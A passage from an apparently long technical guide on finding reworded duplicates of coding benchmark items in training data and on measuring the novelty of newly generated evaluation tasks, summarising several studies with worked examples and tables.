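A developer with billions of documents needs an automatic rule, so longer runs and high thresholds make sense. A team with 500 tasks can use 5-grams, sort the matches by the length of the longest shared run, and read the top 50 pairs. A false alarm then wastes a minute of reading instead of removing a document. The team should check descriptions and solutions separately, because a long solution could otherwise hide a copied sentence. In the solutions, it should expect many matches on common code and look for unusual names, such as the variable c_num that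 the MBPP and w3resource solutions share, or an unusual sequence of steps.

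## Finding duplicates that have been reworded

Reworded duplicates can pass both a banned-word filter and an n-gram check, so builders also have to compare what the tasks require. They usually use embeddings to find the existing tasks most similar to each new one, then have a language model judge whether each pair is the same task.

### Embedding search with a model judge

Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings, u and v, point in the same direction:

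cos(u, v) = Σ u_i v_i / (√Σ u_i² × √Σ v_i²).

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, (1, 2) and (2, 4) score 1, while (1, 2) and (2, 1) score 0.8. Real embeddings usually have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

The team in the running example could search its 500 new tasks like this:

1. Compute an embedding for every new task and for each of the 1,138 problems in HumanEval and MBPP.
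2. Calculate the cosine similarity between each new task and every reference problem.
3. Keep the ten most similar reference problems for each new task.
4. Show these 5,000 pairs to a language model and ask whether the two tasks are the same.
5. Have a person read the pairs that the model flags.

The first stage mainly saves money. *TRACER* (Di, Huang and Zhang, 2026) estimates that judging 13,489 pairs with GPT-5 costs about $129, or roughly one cent per pair. At that price, judging the 5,000 pairs would cost about $50, while comparing every new task with every reference problem would cost about $5,400.

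### The first experiments with reworded test items

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) proposed this two-stage search in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, after showing how much reworded test items can raise a score. They had a language model rewrite benchmark items and discarded versions that a standard overlap check could still detect. For HumanEval, the rewritten programs had different names, coding styles and implementations. They then trained CodeLlama 13B, an open code model, on the rewritten items.

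| Training data added | HumanEval score |
|---|---|
| None | 36.0% |
| Test items translated into C | 48.2% |
| Test items translated into five programming languages | 67.1% |
| Test items reworded in Python | 81.1% |
| Original test items | 100% |

GPT-4 scored 67.0% at the time. The experiment was an extreme case because all the added data were disguised test items. It shows that rewording an item doesn't make it harmless, but it doesn't show how much a few reworded items in a large corpus would matter.

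Yang, Chiang and colleagues compared detection methods on 100 reworded pairs and 100 random pairs. They measured F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). On the reworded Python problems, a 10-gram check scored 0, the better of two embedding models scored 0.94, and the search with a model judge scored 0.995. On problems translated into C, the embedding score fell to 0.77 and the judge's to 0.97. But random pairs are easier to tell apart than the pairs a real search returns, which are mostly on similar subjects.

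They also found reworded versions of 21 of the 164 HumanEval problems (12.8%) in CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 programming examples that an OpenAI model wrote using the Self-Instruct method. This matters to evaluation builders because the model was supposed to write new tasks. One of the reworded problems asks for the sum of all numbers from 1 to n. That match doesn't show that the model remembered HumanEval, since people set this exercise long before the benchmark existed.

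### Why a similarity threshold is not enough

No single similarity cutoff works for all subjects, so a builder can't reliably replace the judge with a rule that rejects every task above one. Yang, Chiang and colleagues found that in MMLU, a cutoff of 0.8 might suit abstract algebra but would miss reworded sociology questions, while a cutoff of 0.4 would flag many algebra questions that only cover similar topics.

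Xin (2026), in *What Should We Remove?*, measured the problem in mathematics by comparing 16 collections of training problems with six benchmarks. Two reviewers labelled 594 pairs without seeing their similarity scores. The table gives results for 146 of these pairs, from collections and benchmark questions that Xin set aside for testing.

| Removal rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 100% | 7% |
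| Similarity of at least 0.80 | 16% | 99% |
| Similarity of at least 0.90 | 67% | 88% |
| Similarity of at least 0.95 | 82% | 63% |
| Mainly a model judge | 98% | 98% |

The similarity rules also removed problems with high word overlap. The judge's 98% recall covers only duplicates that the initial search had found, so it doesn't mean that the judge would find nearly every duplicate in the data. On the other 448 pairs, the judge's precision was 95%, or 81% if pairs that the reviewers couldn't decide on count as errors.

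In a separate sample, Xin checked 59 training problems that the 0.80 rule would remove, and 52 of them were distinct from every benchmark problem they had matched. The reviewers counted a problem with the same template but different numbers as distinct. Under a wider definition of contamination, fewer of these removals would be mistakes.

A threshold also doesn't carry over from one embedding model to another. Spiesberger and colleagues found that 60% to 85% of the pairs they examined with a similarity above 0.8 were duplicates. But with the same cutoff, UniXcoder, an embedding model for code, found only 0.2% of the MBPP duplicates they had already confirmed. It is therefore safer to use similarity only to choose which pairs to send to the judge.

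### The search of Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues ran the largest search of this kind for coding benchmarks. They computed embeddings for all of the data used to fine-tune Olmo 3 into an assistant and a 1% sample of its pretraining data, about 260 GB of text in total. This took two days on eight high-end GPUs.

For each benchmark item, one study took the closest 0.1% of texts in each of five training datasets. Gemini 3 Flash judged the item paired with each of either the top 100 or a random 100 of these texts. Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger model, then checked the pairs that Flash had flagged.

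Every MBPP item had at least one semantic duplicate among its top 100 matches, as did 75.9% of the Codeforces problems. But only 28.4% of the Codeforces problems had a duplicate as their closest match, so a team that checks only the closest match could miss most duplicates of harder problems.

The researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand to test the judge, Gemini. It recognised at least 96% of the pairs that stated the same task. It did worse when the training problem asked for more than the benchmark item, missing 16.5% of such pairs for MBPP and 30.4% for Codeforces. It wrongly marked at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates in any category as duplicates.

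The researchers treat their figures as lower bounds because the judge missed more real duplicates than it reported false ones, and the search covered only a sample of the pretraining data. This reasoning is convincing for the number of duplicate pairs, but less so for the share of items with at least one duplicate. If a judge wrongly accepted 1% of distinct pairs, an item compared with 100 unrelated texts would have a 63% chance of at least one false match.

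The second judge reduces this risk, which hardly matters for MBPP, where 40% of the sampled close matches counted as duplicates. The Codeforces figure is less certain because those problems had only a few duplicates each. The second judge's test was also looser than the study's definition. A training problem only had to provide "significant algorithmic insight" for a major part of the benchmark problem, rather than be enough to solve it.

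The researchers then tested how many of the confirmed pairs existing filters would have removed.

| Filter | Codeforces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5's full pipeline | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| GPT-4's 50-character match | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3's 13-gram match | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's full pipeline | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| MinHash, a fast estimate of Jaccard similarity, with 13-grams | 0.09% | 0.00% |
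| Detection of copied code | Not run | 0.21% |
| UniXcoder embeddings with a threshold of 0.8 | Not run | 0.20% |
| All combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

No single filter removed more than about 6.5%. The Olmo team had already filtered its data, which may have removed some easily detected copies before the search began. The filters did better on Codeforces than on MBPP, probably because 15.3% of Codeforces duplicates were nearly word for word, compared with 2.2% for MBPP. Many MBPP descriptions are also too short to contain a 13-gram.

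Spiesberger and colleagues found only one mention of a semantic check in reports on nine earlier models, for Gemini 2.5, and it gave no details. This is beginning to change. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes checking fine-tuning data with an n-gram index and an embedding index, although *K2-Horizon*, from the same year, still uses only n-grams.

### How training on duplicates changes scores

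Finding duplicates doesn't show that they helped the model, so Spiesberger and colleagues split three benchmarks in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half. They tested it on the original items from this "seen" half, on the "unseen" half, and on a related benchmark as a control. The three benchmarks were MBPP, ZebraLogic and a set of 250 murder mysteries from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark whose stories are each built from a tree of facts.

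The researchers wrote new stories from the same MuSR trees, sometimes changing facts that didn't affect the solution. For ZebraLogic, they reworded the puzzles, reordered the clues or swapped one category for another, such as colours for shapes. For MBPP, Claude Opus 4.5 reworded each question and wrote different Python solutions. The ranges in the table cover several kinds of semantic duplicate.

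| Benchmark | Duplicates | Score before | Seen half after | Unseen half after | Control before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 28.3%, 27.7% |
| MuSR | Semantic | 66.0% | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% | 28.3%, 28.3–29.8% |
| ZebraLogic | Exact | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 50.1%, 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic | Semantic | 36.9% | 28.0–39.2% | 28.4–36.8% | 50.1%, 49.3–50.7% |
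| MBPP | Exact | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.3%, 49.2% |
| MBPP | Semantic | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3%, 67.0% |

On MuSR, the unseen half improved as much as the seen half, while the score on the control, a set of detective stories called TrueDetective, barely changed. The researchers call this shallow generalization, meaning that the model improves on one benchmark's items but not on related tasks. The evidence for the lack of improvement on related tasks is weak, because TrueDetective was so hard that Olmo 3 scored close to random guessing both times.

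Training Olmo 3 on semantic duplicates of ZebraLogic puzzles barely raised its scores, and the version that combined all three changes lowered them by almost 9 points. The researchers suggest that the changes made the puzzles and their worked answers too different from the originals. Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of ZebraLogic, so many of the puzzles treated as unseen weren't new to it. The control was also a poor match because it consisted of science questions.

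On MBPP, exact duplicates mostly helped on the seen half, while semantic duplicates helped on both halves. The 7-point gain on the unseen half is uncertain because each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points. Semantic duplicates also raised the score on a different benchmark, HumanEval, by almost 12 points, so the model may have become better at short Python functions in general. Claude's varied solutions, with a comment above each line, may also have been better training material than the MBPP originals.

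Fine-tuning on similar texts that were not duplicates raised scores by less than 3 points on MuSR and MBPP and lowered them on ZebraLogic. This suggests that a shared topic alone doesn't produce the gains. But the closest texts to MuSR in the corpus had a similarity of only about 0.4 and weren't murder puzzles of the same kind, so they are a weak comparison.

Another experiment used a more realistic number of duplicates. Since about 40% of the closest 0.1% of texts were duplicates of a given MBPP item, the researchers estimated a natural rate of 4 in 10,000. They applied this rate to MuSR by adding four semantic duplicates of each of 125 seen items to a set of 10,000 training examples, replacing 500 of the ordinary ones. After ten passes through the data, three models scored higher on the unseen items than the same models trained without duplicates:

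| Model | Without duplicates | With semantic duplicates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 11.4 points |

All three differences are statistically significant. However, Olmo showed no gain after five passes, and part of the later difference arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse. The rate also matches what occurs naturally for MBPP, not for MuSR, which had no duplicates in the data the researchers searched. Because every seen item had four duplicates, MuSR mysteries made up 5% of all training examples.

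The researchers note that they used LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added parameters, and that full training might have different effects. The results are good evidence that a modest number of semantic duplicates can raise a score, but the size of the increase probably varies a lot between benchmarks.

The gains on unseen items also complicate Singh and colleagues' comparison of flagged and unflagged items. If duplicates of some items also raise scores on the rest, the comparison underestimates the effect of contamination. Replacing the flagged tasks in a generated set may also leave some of the advantage in place if the remaining tasks follow the same pattern.

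### Finer categories of overlap

A yes-or-no judgement hides the difference between the same task and a similar one. Di and colleagues use four categories:

| Category | Benchmark task | Training task |
|---|---|---|
| Functionally identical | Return the largest number in a list | Find the largest number in an array |
| Nearly identical | Return the largest number in a list | Return the largest number and its position |
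| Shared logic | Return the longest string, with a rule for ties | Print the longest string |
| Unrelated | Reverse a string | Find the shortest path in a graph |

One system first has a model rewrite every task in a standard format that lists its goal, input, output and constraints. It then labels pairs of tasks with a similarity of at least 0.9 as functionally identical and pairs at or below 0.6 as unrelated. A model judges the pairs in between. Finally, the system drops pairs in which either task is trivial, such as adding up a list.

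On 540 hand-labelled pairs, the system with GPT-5 had an average F1 of 0.91 across the four categories, compared with 0.37 for similarity thresholds alone. Leaving out the rewriting step lowered the system's score from 0.91 to 0.72, so standardising descriptions seems worthwhile for generated tasks too, especially if a story obscures a familiar problem.

Di and colleagues also tested the method by Yang, Chiang and colleagues, using GPT-5 as its judge. Every pair it flagged was one they had labelled contaminated, but it found only 17% of the contaminated pairs. It probably missed so many because Di and colleagues defined contamination more broadly. The older method looks for the same task in different words, but of the 265 pairs they counted as contaminated, only 29 were functionally identical and 128 merely shared their logic.

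The boundaries between the finer categories are unclear. The two longest-string tasks differ only in a rule for ties, so they could easily count as nearly identical. Confusion between neighbouring categories caused 37% of GPT-5's errors. A builder who uses such labels should give the judge a few borderline examples.

### Running one task's solution on the other's tests

Running code can reveal duplicate programming tasks without anyone having to compare the descriptions. If a solution to an old task passes the tests for a new one, the two tasks are probably equivalent.

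Zheng, Decugis and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?*, used this check before fine-tuning a model. They had collected solutions to 7,238 CodeContests problems and wanted to test the model on TACO, a collection that partly draws on the same sources. Exact text matching would have missed many copies because the two collections format formulas differently. They therefore took these steps:

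1. Find pairs of problems whose descriptions have a similarity above 0.8.
2. Take the first five solutions to the TACO problem.
3. Run them on all available tests for the CodeContests problem.
4. Treat the pair as contaminated if any solution passes.

This flagged 288 of the 7,238 problems, or 4%, and the researchers removed them. They didn't measure how often the check was wrong.

Running the old solution against the new task's tests can miss duplicates. The two tasks may expect different input formats, or the new task may have several correct answers while its tests accept only one. The old solution may also be wrong. One semantic duplicate that Spiesberger and colleagues found is a C-style function for the volume of a sphere. It contains 4/3, which C evaluates as 1 because both numbers are integers, so it returns the wrong volume. The function would fail the tests, although a judge can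 still recognise the task.

The check also misses old tasks that require more than the new one. A function that returns the largest number and its position fails a test whose expected output is only the number, although anyone who can write that function can solve the simpler task.

Weak tests cause the opposite error by making different tasks look like duplicates. Suppose a new task's only test is to flatten [1, [2, [3, 4]]]. A function that flattens the list and then sorts it would also pass, because the numbers are already in order. Adding a test with [3, [1, 2]] would distinguish the two tasks.

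The reworded version of MBPP 297 is a task to return every value in a list "with no inner lists left". An embedding search would probably place the original among the closest matches, though perhaps not first, since MBPP has other tasks about nested lists. A judge should then find that both tasks take a list nested to any depth and return the same values in the same order.

To run the check by execution, the team may have to rename the MBPP solution's function so that the new tests can call it. Given [1, [2, [3, 4]]], the solution returns [1, 2, 3, 4], as the new task requires. It also handles empty inner lists correctly, so it should pass any reasonable set of tests. Either check would therefore catch a task that the keyword list and the n-gram search had missed.

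The reference set is small enough that the team could skip the embeddings and run all 1,138 reference solutions on every new task's tests. Most would fail immediately because they take a different type of input. A solution that passes could reveal a duplicate even when the two descriptions look nothing alike, although a person would still have to check for accidental passes.

### Where sameness ends

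The finding that every MBPP item has a duplicate depends on a broad definition of "duplicate". When Spiesberger and colleagues classified a sample of the MBPP pairs, only 19.3% were ordinary paraphrases, while 42.9% were different problems with the same underlying algorithm. For Codeforces, the share of different problems with the same algorithm was 63.2%.

In some of these pairs, a model that has seen one problem still has to reason to solve the other. MBPP 125 asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any substring of a binary string. The study matches it with a well-known exercise, finding the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list. The same solution works if each 0 is counted as +1 and each 1 as −1, but a model that knows the exercise still has to work out that conversion.

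Changed numbers are another borderline case. Yang, Chiang and colleagues found two school mathematics problems that differ only in people's names and ages, and they left open whether such a pair counts as contamination. The question matters less for most programming tasks, because a function has to work for any valid input, so changing the numbers in its tests doesn't create a new task.

Almost every elementary task has a precedent. Di and colleagues exclude trivial tasks because they appear in so many tutorials that a match is weak evidence of a leak. This step removed 18.6% of the pairs their system had flagged, and it would probably also remove their own example of two identical tasks, finding the largest number in a list. Excluding trivial tasks makes sense when estimating how much of a benchmark has leaked, but it is the wrong rule for a builder who wants unfamiliar tasks.

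The builder therefore has to decide which kinds of overlap matter. The table compares four possible tasks with MBPP 297. The categories come from Di and colleagues, but the judgements are only illustrative.

| New task | Category | Is knowing the MBPP solution enough? | Does the MBPP solution pass the new tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return every value in order, with no inner lists left | Functionally identical | Yes | Yes |
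| Do the same, but leave out repeated values | Nearly identical | Not quite | No |
| Return how deeply the lists are nested | Shared logic | No | No |
| Calculate a parking fee | Unrelated | No | No |

If the evaluation is meant to measure basic Python skills, the team can reject the first task, probably the second as well, and keep the other two. Going through a nested list is one of those skills.

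If the evaluation is meant to show how models handle unfamiliar problems, the third task is doubtful too. But banning all shared logic would leave very few one-sentence Python tasks, so the team would need longer tasks that combine several steps in unusual ways. Even then, a judge could find a precedent for each step, and the team would have to decide whether the combination is new enough.

Whatever rule the team chooses, it should set that rule before looking at the tested models' scores and report how many tasks fall into each category. Readers learn little from a claim that no duplicates remain if they don't know whether the second and third tasks in the table would have counted as duplicates.

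## Requiring and measuring novelty

A duplicate search rejects tasks that match an old one. A novelty requirement goes further and demands that new tasks differ from the reference set by some amount. Researchers have measured at least four different things under the name of novelty:

- Distance: how far new items lie from existing ones, usually according to their embeddings.
- Solution method: whether a solution uses techniques that earlier solutions didn't.
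- Judgement: whether a person or a model considers an item new.
- Score pattern: whether a set of items ranks models differently from existing benchmarks.

These measures can give different results for the same task. The parking-fee task is probably far from most of MBPP in embedding space, since MBPP is mostly about lists, strings and numbers. But the task's solution is simple arithmetic, a programming teacher may well have set something similar, and a set of such tasks would probably rank models much as MBPP does. Calling an evaluation novel without naming the measure therefore tells readers little.

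### Moving away from seed problems

Garg, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *InfoSynth*, describe a system that generates Python problems from existing ones and measures how far the new set has moved. The existing problems, called seeds, come from MBPP or from LeetCode, a website for practising programming interviews. GPT-4o does the writing, in roughly these steps:

1. Choose mutation or crossover at random. Mutation turns one seed into an easier, an equally difficult and a harder problem. Crossover combines ideas from several seeds and also produces three candidates.
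2. Keep the two candidates whose embeddings are least similar to the seeds and to the problems generated so far.
3. Write a solution and tests, run them, and revise both using the results.
4. Remove problems with very similar wording, using MinHash with a similarity threshold of 0.75.
5. Discard problems whose solutions still fail, and add missing details to the remaining descriptions, such as what to return for an empty list.

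In one example of mutation, the seed asks for the sum of an array, and the harder version allows the array to contain nested lists at any depth. This is a real change from the seed, but a programmer who knows the solution to MBPP 297 can use it to flatten the array and then add up the result. Step 2 could easily miss this overlap because the system works in ten separate groups, and in the main MBPP run each group compares its candidates with only 30 randomly chosen seeds and its own new problems. A set of 1,138 reference problems is small enough for a team to compare every candidate with all of them.

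### Novelty as KL divergence

To score a whole set, Garg and colleagues treat the embeddings of the old items as samples from a probability distribution p, and those of the new items as samples from a distribution q. They define novelty as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of q from p:

D(q‖p) = ∫ q(x) log[q(x)/p(x)] dx.

This is zero if the distributions are identical and large if many new items lie where old ones are rare. Nobody knows p and q exactly, so the researchers estimate the divergence from distances between items:

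D ≈ (d/m) Σ log[ν_k(i)/ρ_k(i)] + log[n/(m − 1)].

Here n is the number of old items, m is the number of new items, and d is the embedding dimension. The sum runs over the new items, and the logarithms are natural. For new item i, ν_k(i) is the distance to its k-th nearest old item, and ρ_k(i) is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other new items.

Suppose the embeddings have only one dimension, the old items are at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and k = 1. The table shows the scores of three possible sets of new items.

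| New items | Distances to nearest old item | Distances to nearest new item | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 11, 12 | 7, 8, 9 | 1, 1, 1 | 2.77 |
| 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| 10, 10.1, 10.2 | 7, 7.1, 7.2 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 4.96 |

For the set at 10, 11 and 12, the average of log 7, log 8 and log 9 is 2.07, and log(4/2) adds 0.69. For the set between the old items, each logarithm is log 0.5, or −0.69, so their average cancels the 0.69 that log(4/2) adds.

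The set at 10, 10.1 and 10.2 gets the highest score, although its items are nearly identical. Under the definition, a distribution concentrated in a small empty region diverges strongly from the old one, so a generator could raise its novelty score by writing the same unusual task many times.

Garg and colleagues also measure diversity, which they define as the entropy of a set's distribution. Larger distances between the set's items raise their diversity estimate but lower their novelty score. They report a trade-off between novelty and diversity in their generated sets, and at least part of it seems to follow from the formulas. A builder should report both scores.

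An average can also hide a few copies. If one task in a set of 500 is a near-copy of an old one, its logarithm might be 6 lower as a result, but the average would fall by only 0.012 before multiplication by d.

The researchers start with embeddings of 768 numbers and shrink them with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together. They recommend 8 to 12 dimensions and a k of about 4. All sets in a comparison must go through UMAP together, so scores from separate runs aren't comparable. The estimate can be negative, which is impossible for a true KL divergence. This happened when they compared LeetCode problems on one topic with the full LeetCode collection. They therefore recommend the scores only for relative comparisons.

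As a check, Garg and colleagues measured existing benchmarks against MBPP. LeetCode and APPS scored high and HumanEval scored low, as most programmers would expect. This supports using the measure to rank sets by how different their subject matter is. It doesn't show that models remember less about high-scoring sets, and Garg and colleagues don't claim that their method produces contamination-free items.

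### How correctness checks reduce novelty

The generated sets were generally more novel than their seeds, but novelty fell when the system discarded problems with failing solutions and rewrote the remaining descriptions. Garg and colleagues attribute the drop to memorization. The generator has more trouble solving problems unlike those in its training data, so more of its solutions to them fail. If the tested model was trained on similar data, filtering out problems with failing solutions also favours problems familiar to that model.

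It is less clear whether choosing the least similar candidates increased novelty. The text of *InfoSynth* says this step improved both novelty and diversity, but the captions of the corresponding plots report higher diversity and lower novelty. The step also made the MBPP-based problems easier for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 74.7% of those generated with it, compared with 64.8% of those generated without it and 70.9% of MBPP itself. *InfoSynth* attributes this to GPT-4o's struggle to write difficult problems that weren't conceptually close to the seeds. A high score on a generated set therefore doesn't show that its items lack novelty.

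The team in the running example should measure novelty after all its other filters, because filtering may leave a set that is less novel than the first drafts. It can also keep more of the unfamiliar tasks by having a stronger model or a person try to repair failed solutions before the tasks are discarded.

### Banning solution techniques

A builder can ban solution techniques instead of words. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this denial prompting in *Benchmarking Language Model Creativity*. They have GPT-4 solve a problem and list the techniques in its solution, such as a for loop or recursion. They then pick one technique at random, add a ban on it to the problem, and ask for another solution, repeating this up to five times.

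The resulting dataset, NeoCoder, has 199 Codeforces problems of the easiest rating, with 30 human solutions to each. If T is the set of techniques in a model's solution and H is the set of techniques in the human solutions to the same problem, the novelty of the solution is

|T \ H| / |T|,

the share of its techniques that no human solution used. A program with three techniques, of which only recursion is missing from the human solutions, scores 1/3. The overall creativity score counts this share only if the program is correct and obeys every ban. These are GPT-4's results:

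| Bans | Correct programs | Programs that obey all bans | Techniques absent from human solutions | Creativity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.1% | 100% | 4.5% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 11.6% | 75.4% | 11.9% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 5.2% | 33.0% | 12.4% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 2.1% | 14.4% | 15.3% | 0.0% |

GPT-4 is an old model, so its success rates are out of date and the direction of the changes is more informative. The bans led to more unusual techniques, but these increasingly appeared in programs that were wrong or broke the rules. The procedure also ran out of techniques to ban, and only 97 of the 199 problems reached five bans.

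NeoCoder measures the novelty of solutions. Banning a technique can make an old item look new even when a familiar solution still works. For example, if the team adds "without recursion" to MBPP 297, the MBPP solution still works because it uses a stack. If the team bans the stack instead, the recursive function in Olmo 3's training data still works. A ban therefore makes an item new only if it rules out every solution the tested model is likely to have learned.

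*CreativeBench* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) developed the method further. In one part of the benchmark, a model looks at the latest solution and adds a ban that rules out its approach. A second model then has a limited number of attempts to solve the problem under all the bans so far. If it succeeds, the ban stays and the process repeats; otherwise the process stops. This prevents the bans from making a problem impossible, but it also limits the items to those the second model can solve.

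They measure the novelty of a solution u relative to a baseline solution v as

N(u, v) = [1 − cos(e_u, e_v)] + [1 − J(u, v)].

The first bracket is the distance between the embeddings of the two programs. J is the Jaccard similarity of their sets of four-character sequences, so the second bracket is small when a program copies most of the baseline's text. With a cosine similarity of 0.8 and a Jaccard similarity of 0.3, the novelty is 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9.

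For problems with bans, the baseline is a solution to the same problem without the bans. A high score shows that the bans changed the program, but the new program may still be a textbook alternative. NeoCoder's comparison with 30 human solutions is a stricter test of whether a method is unusual. *CreativeBench* reports that its creativity rankings agreed well with experts' rankings, with a rank correlation of 0.78. But its creativity score is novelty multiplied by correctness, so the agreement doesn't validate the novelty measure separately.

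The other part of *CreativeBench* is more directly useful for writing new items. GPT-4.1 merges programs from different areas into one, runs the result to create tests, and then writes a problem that the merged program solves. Every item therefore starts from working code, and the builder knows which old programs went into it. Experts accepted 89.1% of a sample of 300 items from both parts as valid, meaning that the tests were correct and matched the description. The figure does not measure whether the problems were new.

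The researchers also tested Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on the benchmark. Larger models solved more problems, but the novelty of their programs stayed flat or fell. A larger generator may likewise write more reliable but more conventional tasks, though nobody has tested this directly.

### Originality and quality

Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, tested denial prompting on OLMo-7B-Instruct, whose training data is public, so they could measure originality as the share of n-grams in its output that never occurred in that data. GPT-4o rated the quality of the output. They defined novelty as the harmonic mean of originality and quality, which is low if either is low.

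The model completed stories, wrote lines of poetry and solved practical problems by using everyday objects in unusual ways. Each task had 250 prompts. For denial prompting, GPT-4o identified the main concepts in each answer, and the next prompt told the model not to reuse them. A simpler prompt asked only for rare, high-quality output.

| Task | Measure | Ordinary prompt | Request for novelty | Denial prompting |
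|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Quality | 0.852 | 0.780 | 0.738 |
| Stories | Unseen 6-grams | 68.0% | 69.4% | 73.0% |
| Poetry | Quality | 0.617 | 0.591 | 0.591 |
| Poetry | Unseen 6-grams | 86.6% | 89.6% | 89.9% |
| Tool use | Quality | 0.620 | 0.548 | 0.555 |
| Tool use | Unseen 6-grams | 78.1% | 77.4% | 78.0% |

Both prompts made stories and poetry slightly more original but reduced their quality. On tool use, they reduced quality without making the answers more original. Padmakumar and colleagues conclude that prompting barely shifts the trade-off between originality and quality. Further training had a much larger effect. On poetry, the instruction-trained model scored 0.617 for quality, against 0.394 for the base version, and was also more original, with 86.6% unseen 6-grams against 56.9%.

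They also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model chooses unlikely tokens. Raising it made the base model's output more original, but beyond a certain point quality fell so much that overall novelty declined. The best temperature differed between tasks.

These experiments tested a small model on creative writing, so a current model might do better at writing programming tasks. A task with unseen n-grams can also still be a reworded duplicate. A builder should check quality whenever a prompt asks for more novelty, because the added originality may come from unclear or faulty tasks.

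### Novelty according to judges

Experienced problem setters can recognise an old idea in a new story, but it is doubtful whether models can replace them. In *AutoCode*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had models create contest problems by adding, removing or changing conditions in Codeforces problems. The models also wrote an efficient solution and a slow but simple one for each problem, and the system kept the problem only if the two solutions' answers matched on all tests. This check raised the share of correct reference solutions from 86% to 94%.

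The check discards some unfamiliar problems, like the one in *InfoSynth*. About 4.2% of the generated problems were solvable, but the generator couldn't solve them, and the system has no automatic way to keep them.

Expert competitive programmers then rated each problem's novelty "yes" if it was new even to experienced setters, "no" if it duplicated or closely resembled an existing problem, and "unknown" if they couldn't tell. The researchers report that 23% of the problems had novel or creative designs. The researchers also observed that models mostly combined known algorithms and tricks, whereas the experts looked for new ways of reasoning.

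OpenAI's o3 judged the same problems, and its judgments had a correlation with the experts' of only 0.11 for novelty and 0.07 for quality. On quality, the correlation was 0.72 between o3 and GPT-4o and 0.71 among the experts. There are no such figures for novelty, so some of the disagreement between o3 and the experts on novelty may come from disagreement among the experts themselves. Even so, agreement between two models is clearly poor evidence that experts would agree with them.

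Problems that the experts considered novel were on average 498 Elo points harder than their seeds, compared with 108 for the others. Codeforces rates difficulty in Elo points, and its easiest problems are rated 800. New ideas may make a problem harder, or experts may be more willing to call a hard problem new. Either way, a strict novelty requirement, like a keyword ban, is likely to make an evaluation harder.

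### Asking for original test questions

In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test in which each question has an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

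In half the sessions, the models had to invent questions. In the other half, they had to find existing trick questions that weren't already part of the test. For invented questions, the novelty rubric had three levels:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Neither a known test question nor a common trick question |
| 0.5 | A superficial variation of a known test question |
| 0 | A copy or near-copy of a test question, or an existing trick question |

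Three models judged each question for novelty, and only a score of 1 passed. The judges had a list of published test questions to compare against, but had to rely on memory to recognise other trick questions. A question also needed an obvious wrong answer, a single right answer, clear wording and fairly simple mathematics. It failed if any judge found a fault on any criterion.

Only 22 of the 128 invented questions (17%) passed, compared with 37 of 128 (29%) in the search task. After the models reflected on their failures and tried again, the average pass rates rose to 28% for invented questions and 60% for the search task. About 85% of the failed retries repeated the original type of fault, somewhat more than the roughly 75% the researchers estimated would occur by chance because a few types of fault were so common.

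The pass rate reflects more than novelty, since questions could fail for other reasons. But copying was a persistent problem. In one search session, o4-mini chose a riddle about lily pads that double in area every day, reasoning that it wasn't part of the test, although it is one of the test's standard questions. After the judges rejected it, o4-mini chose it again with the same justification. The models could list the standard questions when asked, but they apparently didn't use this knowledge to check their own work.

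Two graduate students reviewed a fifth of the judgements. Their agreement with the model judges was moderate, with a kappa of 0.54 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement), almost the same as their agreement with each other before discussion, 0.55. The agreement between the students and the model judges was much better than the correlation in *AutoCode*, though the two statistics aren't directly comparable. The reflection-test judges also had an easier task, because they were given a short list of published questions and a narrow definition of copying.

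Letting any single judge reject an item makes the check strict. If three judges each wrongly rejected 10% of good items, and their mistakes were independent, they would together reject 27% of good items. A team that can easily generate replacements may accept this, but it should check whether the rejected items share a topic or style.

### New patterns of model scores

Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBencher*, use "novelty" for something quite different. They consider a benchmark novel if existing benchmarks can't predict how models will rank on it. They collect models' accuracies on old benchmarks and fit a linear regression that predicts their accuracies on the new one. If v is the list of actual accuracies and v̂ is the list of predictions,

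novelty = 1 − rank correlation(v̂, v).

For example, suppose the regression predicts the order A, B, C, D for four models, and the actual order is A, B, D, C. Spearman's rank correlation is 0.8, so the novelty is 0.2.

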